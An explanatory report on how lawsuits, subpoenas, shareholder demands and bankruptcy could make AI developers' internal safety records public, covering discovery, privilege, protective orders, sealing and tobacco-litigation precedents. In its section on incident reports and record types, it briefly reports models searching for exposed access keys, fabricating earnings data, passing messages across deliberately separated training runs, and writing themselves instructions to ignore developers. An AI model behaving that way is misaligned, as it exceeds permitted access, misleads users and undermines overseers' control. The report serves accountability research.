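# What Court and Bankruptcy Records Could Reveal About Safety Practice Inside AI Companies

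## Safety claims, internal records and the kinds of evidence courts produce

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish a good deal about how they keep those systems safe, but they keep far more private, including raw test results, meeting minutes, budgets and messages between engineers. In the United States, a lawsuit, a state investigation, a shareholder's demand or a bankruptcy can force a company to hand over these records. Some of them end up in public court files, where anyone can compare them with what the company has published.

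A safety claim is a checkable public statement by an AI developer about how it tests, reviews, monitors or restricts its models, such as "We finish our biological-weapons tests before release." The term excludes statements like "We take safety seriously," which no document could prove false.

### Where developers make safety claims

Most of the promises are in safety frameworks, which are published documents saying which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that have published one since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. The frameworks define capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and commit the developer to tests for each. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of any material change,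 the new text with a justification. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how specific these promises can be. Before release, every covered model goes through automated tests. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. For a model that reaches a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on the protections in place and how well they work. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards too weak. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the document,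 after one of its models neared the critical threshold for hacking ability.

A framework contains promises about the future, while a system card, the report published with a model on its abilities, limits and safety tests, contains statements about what the developer has already done. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on the company's internal use of the model, on its biological, hacking and self-improvement abilities, and on safeguards. Some cards also describe how the test results were reviewed. OpenAI (2025) stated, when it announced the card for its o3 and o4-mini models, that the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results of the framework's tests.

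Incident reports are a newer source of evidence. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models misbehaving, summarized in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In one, a model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, then made up earnings data when it could not get the real figures. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board across training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

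### Why an outsider can seldom check them

Most outside assessors work from public documents and public products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that these rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer gives assessors more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of what they write. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, reads what they publish and also sends them a questionnaire, but its *AI Safety Index* (2026) still lists as unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release against the wishes of the company's executives.

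Some of developers' reasons for withholding safety information are good. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has responded by giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the access of an employee and letting it publish its conclusions.

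It is unclear how much that helps the public. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 has a public version and a private one, which METR read. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The number matters because Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), makes a doubling in the rate of AI progress part of one of its thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already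 crossed an early-warning threshold. The public sentence was not false, but it hid how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

The public cannot redo METR's judgment either. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and did so, which lets readers know roughly where evidence is missing. System cards usually don't tell them that.

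Even safety promises are hard to track, because developers revise them. Zhu traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the frameworks and compared each change with the developer's own account of the revision. Developers failed to identify 64% of material changes under a strict standard, which requires the account to make clear what changed and in which direction, and 30% under a lenient one, which accepts a vague mention. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. A language model did the first round of coding and no human coded independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Disclosure also varies between and within companies. Anthropic publishes a full marked-up text for recent revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework from its host site, so readers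 can no longer compare them.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the same opacity makes it hard to establish who is liable once harm has happened. Unlike a reader of system cards, a court can order a company to produce the underlying records.

### Records that could confirm or refute a claim

Six kinds of internal record matter most, and each bears on claims that developers have really made.

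- Test results, with their dates. OpenAI's framework has every covered model tested before release. Dated result files, with the version number of the model, would confirm or refute that for any given launch. The version matters as much as the date, since a developer may go on training a model after testing it.
- Release approvals. A system card may state that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results. OpenAI has also committed to documenting the group's decisions and its reasoning, so the paper ought to exist, and it would reveal whether the review came before the launch and whether leadership overruled the advice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, adds a written justification for accepting each model's remaining risk.
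- Staff warnings. OpenAI promises to track and investigate employees' reports that it has broken its own framework. The complaints themselves, and the replies, would test that. They could also bear on the dispute that CBS News covered in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to speak up.
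- Incident logs. In one of its September disclosures OpenAI reported 27 summaries into which a model had inserted instructions to itself, some of them to ignore messages from developers. A log would confirm the number or correct it, and would also bring up any incidents the company chose not to publish.
- Budgets and computing time. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company claims to have paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The usage logs of its computing clusters would settle that almost by themselves. Staffing records could help with another dispute: the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
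- Board papers. Since April 2026 Anthropic has required itself to brief its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power over the company's board, at regular intervals. The briefing papers and their dates would establish whether it does so, and how much bad news reaches the top.

Some of these records will contain little detail or will never have existed, though that may be changing. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Records can also be hard to interpret. METR, which could ask Anthropic's staff what they meant, found that much of the redacted evidence it saw there had several plausible readings.

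### The four channels

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A state attorney general can issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testimony, often before any lawsuit exists. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets shareholders demand to inspect certain books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement. In a bankruptcy, outsiders appointed under court supervision may gain control of the company's records or investigate its conduct. One of these is the examiner, an independent investigator who files a report.

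In all four, a company can hand over a record without making it public. Much of what it produces goes to an opponent or an official under confidentiality terms, and the public sees only what somebody later files openly, reads out in court or releases.

### How much weight each kind of evidence carries

A claim about a company in a news story may be anything from one lawyer's suspicion to a judge's conclusion, and headlines often don't make clear which. Suppose a hypothetical company, Corvane, releases a model called Tern on 1 March and writes in the system card that it completed its biological-weapons tests before release. In fact, it tested an earlier version in February and finished testing the released version only on 10 March. This fact could come out in five forms, from weakest to strongest.

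1. An allegation in a complaint. The plaintiff's lawyers write that, "on information and belief", Corvane released Tern before finishing its tests. In federal court they need some evidence for this, or a reasonable expectation of finding it, but they do not have to prove anything yet. Corvane's written denial carries no more weight than the allegation does.
2. An internal document quoted by one side. A year later the plaintiff's brief quotes an engineer's message of 27 February: "We're shipping Tern without the bio results." The words are genuine. An opponent picked them.
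3. The full document. The court file now includes the whole message, which continues: "for the new build. The old one passed last week and the changes are cosmetic." Corvane looks a good deal better, provided the engineer was right about the changes.
4. Testimony tested by cross-examination, in which the other side's lawyer questions the witness. At trial the engineer repeats that the changes were cosmetic. Under questioning she agrees that the new build could search the web, that the old one could not, and that she had told her manager so.
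5. A finding by a court or an independent investigator. Having heard both sides, the judge finds that Corvane finished testing the released version nine days after launch and that the statement in the system card was false. She also finds no proof that the executives who approved the card knew it.

The order is a rule of thumb. A dated test log can be better evidence than a witness's memory of the test three years later. Findings can also be narrow. If the judge had dismissed the case because the plaintiff suffered no injury, she would not have needed to decide when the tests ended. Readers most often misread early rulings. When a judge decides whether to dismiss a complaint, she generally has to assume for the moment that its factual allegations are true, so a ruling that lets the suit against Corvane proceed is not evidence about the tests. Most civil cases in the United States end without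 a trial, many of them in a settlement that leaves the public with quoted fragments or a few full documents but no finding.

### Time to disclosure

Even a well-proved fact can become public too late to help people decide whether to rely on a model. Time to disclosure is the time between a company learning a fact and the public learning it. At Corvane, it runs from 27 February, when the engineer wrote her message, until the full message enters the public court file, which could be thirty months later. The complaint is filed earlier but doesn't end this period, because the public learns from it only that somebody suspects the fact.

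Measuring this for a real company requires the date it noticed an incident and the date it disclosed it, and outsiders normally have only the second. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 had happened the previous October. If OpenAI noticed it at once, disclosure took about eleven months. If OpenAI found it only in a later review, disclosure took less time. The incident log would show when OpenAI noticed it. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI has since set itself deadlines of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, with longer for complex cases involving third parties. These deadlines are voluntary, and Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

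## How a lawsuit turns internal records into public ones

On 27 February an engineer at Corvane, the hypothetical company described above, wrote, "We're shipping Tern without the bio results." Before a reporter can read that message, it has to still be on a server, someone has to bring a lawsuit to which it is relevant, Corvane's lawyers have to hand it over, and it has to end up in a court filing that no judge has sealed. Corvane's staff make many of the decisions along the way, and a judge may never see the message. The steps below are for a federal civil case, and state courts follow broadly similar ones.

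The copyright litigation against OpenAI shows most of the steps by which a lawsuit makes internal records public. According to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*, The New York Times sued in December 2023, other publishers and authors also sued, and in April 2025 a federal panel brought twelve suits against OpenAI and Microsoft together in Manhattan. Judge Sidney Stein presides. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules first on most document disputes, and Stein can overturn her rulings. The suits are about copying and have little to do with safety, but the same rules would apply to a suit over a false system card.

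### Preservation

Corvane's duty to preserve evidence starts when the company knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter to a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. Its lawyers then normally tell staff in writing to stop deleting things. On 27 February, though, Corvane may have no reason to expect a suit. If its chat software erases everything after thirty days and nobody complains about Tern before the end of March, the message disappears without Corvane breaking any rule.

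Deleting records is riskier once a company expects a lawsuit. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can step in if electronic records are lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order only what is needed to cure the harm. The judge may impose heavier penalties, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost messages were damaging or deciding the whole case against the company, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. That intent is hard to prove when the best proof may have been in the deleted messages.

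Messaging apps that automatically erase messages make this problem worse. OpenAI (2026) accused Elon Musk's companies X and xAI of using them to destroy evidence. The companies had sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025 over the integration of ChatGPT into Apple's devices. OpenAI's brief relies mainly on a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He stated that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal, and that Musk set their messages to disappear within a week, or sooner for more sensitive information. He also did not recall anyone telling him to preserve documents, although xAI and Musk were already in litigation with OpenAI.

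According to OpenAI, X and xAI at first refused to say whether their executives had used such tools to discuss matters relevant to the case, calling the question irrelevant. They later denied it, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody could be currently aware of a message that had been automatically deleted.

That is a fair point, but the accusation comes from an opponent, and the witness now works for OpenAI. OpenAI also quotes stronger evidence from a different case, Twitter's suit against Musk, in which a Delaware court concluded in 2022 that people on Musk's side had probably let relevant Signal messages be deleted automatically. People at OpenAI have used similar tools. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, testified that he sent a memo to board members by disappearing email.

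### The complaint and the motion to dismiss

The plaintiff's choice of claim largely determines which records can become public. If a publisher sues Corvane for copying its books, a message about biological tests is irrelevant and Corvane can withhold it. The OpenAI copyright cases have produced a huge amount of material, but the part that has become public is mostly about books, news articles and chat logs. Anyone who wants release approvals or test results needs a claim that depends on them and a plaintiff with a legal injury that supports the claim.

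Suppose a business customer sues, alleging that it bought access to Tern because of the system card. Corvane will probably ask the judge to dismiss the complaint. To decide, the judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they support a plausible claim. If they don't, the case ends, usually before the customer has seen any internal documents. This is a problem for safety claims because the facts that would make the complaint plausible may be only in Corvane's files.

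Judges can also dismiss part of a case, which generally ends any request for documents that only the dismissed claims could justify. OpenAI's running account of its dispute with the Times, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, lists rulings from April 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 that dismissed claims brought by the Times or by the publisher Ziff Davis.

### Document requests

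If the case survives, the customer's lawyers can ask for documents. Rule 26 entitles them to anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. Proportionality depends on what is at stake, how much money is in dispute, which side has access to the information, what each side can afford, how much the material would help resolve the issues, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit.

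In practice the lawyers negotiate most of this among themselves, including whose accounts Corvane will search, for which dates and with which words. The engineer may be too junior to be included, and a search for "biological weapons" would miss a message that says "bio results." Both sides may overlook these gaps, and the judge hears about the search only if somebody complains.

The dispute over ChatGPT logs shows how broadly the relevance rule can apply. The publishers wanted to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles or substituted for them. They originally requested 1.4 billion logs, according to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), and eventually accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to run search terms over the sample instead of handing over the raw data. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, with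 identifying details removed. The logs covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary chats, deleted chats and enterprise customers' chats.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of these conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and said the publishers conceded this figure. In a letter that Willison (2025) quoted, the company compared the order to letting people who sue Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext." eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reported that Wang refused to reconsider, finding the logs relevant and the privacy safeguards adequate. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported that Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI says it complied.

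OpenAI's percentage was less decisive than it sounds, because measuring how often something happens also requires the cases in which it did not happen. By the same reasoning, if a developer had stated that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, a plaintiff suing over that claim could argue for a large sample of ordinary traffic.

Courts can also order companies to produce personal notes. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce parts of its president's journal, along with 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

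All of this depends on the company describing its own records accurately, and whether OpenAI did so is in dispute. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for misleading them. They cited a September 2024 hearing at which OpenAI said it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. Partly on that basis, the court had the plaintiffs inspect the data themselves, on laptops in a single room in San Francisco. In April 2026 an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, gave a second deposition as the company's official witness. According to the plaintiffs, his testimony showed that OpenAI had been running such searches all along. They also allege that the company deleted or compressed billions of ChatGPT conversations, and kept deleting them after the court ordered it to preserve them.

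OpenAI also allegedly already had about 78 million anonymized conversations, collected before the Times sued, while it was arguing that producing such a set would be a heavy burden. Сизов (2026) describes this database in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* and adds that OpenAI had negotiated the plaintiffs down from a sample of 120 million.

OpenAI disputes this account. In its August response, it accused the news outlets of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case," according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey’s, 2026) reported that the company described its actions as routine practice in a heavily litigated case. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence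 of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models.

Part of this goes beyond allegation, because the court found that Monaco had come ill-prepared to his first deposition and that OpenAI's side had wrongly kept him from answering relevant questions. It ordered a second deposition, which took place six weeks after the deadline for gathering facts and more than two years after the Times first asked for documents. A plaintiff with less money than a national newspaper might well have given up before then.

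### Privilege review

After Corvane finds the engineer's message, its lawyers check the message for privilege. They may withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and they normally list what they withheld so that the other side can object. If the other side objects, the judge decides, often after reading the documents in private.

A lawyer's presence in a conversation does not make it privileged. On 1 October 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over Slack messages and emails about its training process, its plans to acquire more books, and its deletion of material that came from Library Genesis, a pirate library. OpenAI had claimed they were confidential, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that Wang found most of them did not qualify as legal advice.

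The plaintiffs then sought messages from OpenAI's lawyers about the deletion of two training datasets, Books1 and Books2, that came from Library Genesis. OpenAI had deleted them before the litigation began. It told the plaintiffs it did so because of "non-use," but claimed privilege when they asked for communications about its reasons. The messages mattered because a finding that OpenAI knowingly broke copyright law could raise damages to as much as $150,000 per work.

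On 24 November Wang ruled that OpenAI had given up the privilege. She found that it had disclosed one of the reasons it called privileged, had kept changing its position, and had made its own good faith an issue by denying that any infringement was willful. At a hearing in January 2026, Stein said that OpenAI's wavering was "not a good look," according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on 6 February he reversed Wang on every ground. He held that OpenAI revealed no legal advice by saying the datasets were unused, and that denying willfulness is not the same as claiming to have acted in good faith. He agreed with Wang that the plaintiffs had not shown probable cause to think that the lawyers' communications had furthered or concealed a crime. Such a showing would have overridden the privilege. *Judge Stein reverses Magistrate Judge’s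 ruling on OpenAI’s attorney client privilege* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, called the reversal completely correct.

These rulings suggest that Corvane would probably still have to hand over the engineer's message even if she had copied the company's lawyer on it. Corvane could probably keep the exchange secret if she had instead written to the lawyer in confidence to ask whether releasing Tern without the results would break the law.

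The date the tests ended is not privileged in either case. The customer can demand the test log and ask the engineer about it under oath. Stein himself criticized OpenAI for instructing a witness not to answer questions about facts that no privilege covered. But Corvane can hide its discussion of why it went ahead, which often matters most when the question is whether executives knew that a safety claim was false. Withholding that discussion also limits the company's own defense. OpenAI, for example, told Stein that it would offer no evidence at trial about its state of mind. The protection lasts only as long as the people who control the privilege want to keep it, and a bankruptcy can change who controls it.

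### Production under a protective order

If the message is relevant and unprivileged and Corvane hands it over, the customer's lawyers will almost certainly be under a protective order that forbids them to share it. Rule 26(c) lets a judge make such an order for "good cause," meaning that disclosure would cause harm such as embarrassment, oppression or undue expense. The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery* (2012), a guide for judges, cites appeals-court rulings that require the company to justify secrecy document by document.

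The public has no right to see the message at this stage. The leading case is *Seattle Times Co. v. Rhinehart* (1984), in which the leader of a religious group sued a newspaper for defamation. The newspaper wanted to publish information about the group's donors and members that it had only because a court forced the other side to hand it over in discovery. The Supreme Court upheld an order forbidding publication, reasoning that depositions and written questions before trial "were not open to the public at common law."

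The two sides often draft the order themselves, before anyone has looked at the documents, and let each other mark papers "confidential." In the Texas case, X and xAI marked even their answers to the question about disappearing messages as confidential.

*Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely judges look at these agreements. It used software to analyze the dockets, or lists of filings and rulings, of more than 2.2 million federal cases from 2005 to 2014. About 45% of requests for protective orders were joint. Judges granted 95% to 97% of joint requests each year, and more than half of the judges who had considered at least 25 had never refused one.

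The orders that the team read by hand, 300 granted and 100 denied, are better evidence than the approval rate, which could be high just because lawyers ask for reasonable things. According to a review in Jotwell, most of the granted orders never mentioned good cause, and many contained the same errors for which other judges had refused requests. In *Contracting for Confidential Discovery*, Endo examined 100 proposed agreements from January 2018 and also found that courts regularly approved too much secrecy.

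Appeals courts disagree about whether a judge must independently check for good cause when both sides agree. The Third, Sixth and Seventh Circuits require the check, while the Ninth and Eleventh essentially accept the parties' word that good cause exists. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

### Filing and sealing

The engineer's message becomes a judicial record, which the public can normally read, when someone files it with the court. Usually a lawyer does this by attaching it to a motion, such as a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. The customer's lawyers will choose the exhibits that help them win. If they have a better exhibit, or if the case settles first, the message stays in their database until the protective order requires them to return or destroy it.

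Whoever files a document in court can ask the judge to seal it, but the standard at that stage is much stricter than good cause. Most appeals courts require "compelling reasons" for hiding a judicial record, and they expect the judge to review it line by line, seal no more than necessary, and explain the decision publicly. Trade secrets, medical records, national security and children's privacy can qualify as compelling reasons, but harm to a company's reputation does not. The judge has to follow these steps even if both sides want the document sealed, because the right of access belongs to the public.

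A second study of federal dockets suggests that judges seldom refuse requests to seal. *[Sealed Document]* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 2 million federal civil cases filed from 2005 to 2011, following each for up to three years. Judges granted about 90% of requests to seal. Opponents contested only about one request in fourteen, and about three quarters got no response. The researchers also read more than 600 orders by hand and found that 96% granted the request in full. They attributed the difference mostly to software that had mistaken other kinds of rulings for refusals to seal.

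| What the orders contained | Share of orders read by hand |
|---|---|
| Any legal standard | just under half |
| Any attempt to apply the law to the case | 10% |
| A specific finding of fact | 3% |

The orders that cited a standard most often cited good cause, which is usually the wrong standard. More than half of the orders sealed entire filings.

These data are old and include no suits over modern AI models, although the researchers know of no reason to think that practice has changed drastically. Sealing is also less common than the approval rate might suggest. Only about 3% of all the cases had a sealed document, as did about 10% of those that reached summary judgment.

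Secrecy looks much worse in large cases about dangerous products. *Testimony of Dan Levine and Lisa Girion, Reuters News* (2019), given to a House subcommittee, describes a study of 115 of the largest groups of federal product-liability suits from the previous twenty years, which together contained nearly 250,000 cases. Four reporters went through the dockets by hand and found that judges had sealed information relevant to public health or safety in 55 of the 115 (Claims Journal, 2019). In 85% of those 55, the judge gave no explanation. The reporters could not read the sealed material, so they relied on unredacted passages and other filings that described it. They may therefore have misjudged the relevance of some material and missed other sealed evidence altogether.

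Reuters also used software to analyze 3.2 million suits and reported sealed material in at least 65% of product-liability cases. That is hard to reconcile with the 3% and 10% that Engstrom and colleagues found. Differences in the types of cases must explain part of the gap, but the two teams may also have counted differently. The hand-checked figures are safer to rely on.

According to Reuters, this secrecy happens because it suits everyone involved. Companies protect their reputations, plaintiffs' lawyers avoid a costly side dispute, and judges keep their dockets moving. Outsiders can object, but few do. Research by Elizabeth Rowe that Engstrom and colleagues cite found that third parties intervened in fewer than 0.3% of the federal cases with a motion to seal in the most recent year she studied.

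The publishers' motion to punish OpenAI, which is about hidden evidence, has the same problem. In the public copy, what Monaco "admitted" in his second deposition is redacted. Readers can see the accusation and OpenAI's denial without the testimony that would help them decide between the two.

### Unsealing and trial

A judge can lift a seal later if a party asks or an outsider, such as a news organization, intervenes. The side that wants secrecy then has to justify it. In September 2026, a batch of internal OpenAI and Microsoft records was unsealed this way, after both sides had asked Stein for summary judgment. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in one of them Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive." His statement is relevant because a court deciding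 whether copying was fair use considers the harm to the market for the original.

The quotation is genuine, but most readers have seen it as a fragment that the Times's side chose. Lawyers disagree about its importance. The privacy consultant Alan Chapell thought it "likely eviscerates the fair use defense." Another lawyer thought the documents were damaging but far from decisive, because courts have treated some AI training as transformative. The records became public nearly thirty-three months after the Times sued, and any that predate the suit took longer to come out.

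A trial is the last point at which the engineer's message could become public. The judge decides whether the jury may see it, mainly by considering whether it is relevant and whether it would unfairly prejudice jurors. The hearsay rule, which keeps out many statements made outside court, would not usually help Corvane, because an employee's statement about her own work can be used against her employer. Once the customer's lawyer shows the message in open court, reporters can quote it, and Corvane's lawyers can show the jury the rest of it.

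Few messages reach a trial, and Corvane can settle the evening before it starts. The copyright cases may not reach trial either. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the parties were still waiting for Stein's summary judgment ruling at the start of November 2026. If he decides everything on the written filings, any records not filed by then will probably stay private.

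### The case for secrecy

Discovery forces companies to hand over far more documents than a case will use, and many of them concern people who have done nothing wrong. If any page could end up in a newspaper, companies would fight every request. An agreed protective order gets the documents handed over sooner and at lower cost, which is why plaintiffs sign them too. These seem strong reasons for confidentiality while the lawyers are still sorting through the material. They are much weaker once somebody has asked a judge to rely on a document, because that document is then part of the case.

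AI developers have better reasons than most companies to worry about security and trade secrets. Corvane's biological tests might include its staff's questions to Tern and Tern's answers, and a court would be right to seal those. But knowing that the results were missing on 27 February would not help anyone make a weapon, so a judge could black out the dangerous parts and leave the dates. In fewer than 1% of the orders that Engstrom and colleagues read, however, the judge refused a seal on the ground that something narrower, such as redaction, would be enough.

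Privacy was OpenAI's best argument about the chat logs, since the users had no part in the dispute and removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous. In *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the lecturer Ryan Kriger told Bloomberg Law, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." But a company can care about privacy and still keep chats, because some users want their history saved and a company under a preservation order has to keep it. Customers' privacy is no reason, however, to hide what staff wrote to one another about a release.

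At a House hearing in 2009, Judge Mark Kravitz, speaking for the federal judiciary, asked critics for evidence that courts were granting protective orders without good cause. The critics had little beyond anecdotes, and for a long time defenders of the system could also say that judges were already weighing the public interest. The 2024 study now provides much of the evidence Kravitz asked for, at least for the years it covers.

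The remaining argument for secrecy is that it makes settlement cheaper. Companies will pay for silence, and some of that money goes to injured people who would otherwise wait years for a trial. But the people whom the silence puts at risk get none of it. Brooke Melton, a nurse, died when her Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a highway in Georgia. Through their lawsuit, her parents found evidence that some people at General Motors had long known about a defective ignition switch. They wanted to warn other drivers, but a 2011 protective order that both sides had agreed to prevented them. General Motors recalled 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and investigators eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths, some of them while the order was in force. Kevin Vincent, a former chief counsel of the federal road-safety agency, later told Reuters that with the Meltons' evidence "[w]e could have acted sooner."

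## What lawsuits exposed about tobacco, industrial chemicals and opioids

Brooke Melton's parents found evidence against General Motors but had to keep it confidential. In the lawsuits over cigarettes, a chemical used to make Teflon, and prescription opioids, plaintiffs did get company records released, and many of them contradicted the companies' public statements. These lawsuits are the obvious precedents for anyone who expects discovery to uncover similar records at an AI company.

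### Tobacco

On 4 January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, nearly all the leading American cigarette makers ran a newspaper advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers." They said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to support research through a new joint committee. They kept roughly this position for over forty years. In 1972 a Philip Morris vice president said, "If our product is harmful, we'll stop making it." In March 1998 the company's chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified that he did not know whether anybody had died from smoking.

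*Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) compared such statements with the companies' own papers. In 1953 Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists toured the American industry and reported that everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer, except one person who did not formally belong to any tobacco company. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, also at Reynolds, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant."

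Ciresi and his co-authors, who chose the quotations, represented Minnesota against the industry, but they give each document's file number. More importantly, Teague was summarizing other people's published research, so Reynolds was hiding its own scientist's opinion of that research more than the research itself. That opinion could still have mattered a great deal in court. Reynolds had Teague's survey in its files when a jury found for the company in a smoker's suit in 1960, apparently because the plaintiff had not proved that smoking caused his cancer. The appeals court added that a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable."

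Smokers had been suing tobacco companies since 1954. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that the companies produced almost no internal papers until the 1980s, when a handful of cases yielded about 1.7 million pages. A lawyer for Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo that the company won by making the other side spend all its money. In 1994, someone leaked papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He put them in the university library, and the university won the lawsuit that followed, as *The move to open* recounts.

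States then began suing to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota filed in August 1994 and sought documents from the start. They obtained about 35 million pages in four years. The companies' lawyers claimed not to understand requests containing the phrase "smoking and health," and the plaintiffs needed sixteen months and eight trial court orders to get the companies' indexes of their own files.

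The last big fight was over more than 230,000 documents that the companies had withheld as privileged. The judge decided that reading each one would delay the trial for years, so he had a court-appointed reviewer examine them in batches, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. The courts found that many contained science rather than legal advice, and that others had lost their protection because they related to a crime or fraud. On 6 April 1998 the US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the companies handed over about 39,000 documents. They included a report that Rodgman wrote in September 1955, "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies," which Reynolds had listed as confidential information meant to help its lawyers give legal advice.

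The companies settled on 8 May, just before the case was due to go to the jury. They agreed to pay Minnesota about $6.1 billion over 25 years and to keep the documents open to the public. In November, 46 states reached a national settlement that required the companies to put their documents online. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a federal racketeering case that the industry had deceived the public for decades. She ordered it to keep publishing documents from smoking lawsuits, a requirement that eventually ran until 2021, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (2011). Philip Morris called her ruling "not supported by the law or the evidence," the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. The corrective advertisements she ordered did not appear on television until November 2017.

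The UCSF archive began with those leaked papers and grew with some 40 million pages from the national settlement. It now covers several industries and, according to Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*, holds over 26 million documents. It is still growing, and by 2026 it held 4.9 million documents from the e-cigarette company Juul alone, according to Glantz's *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*.

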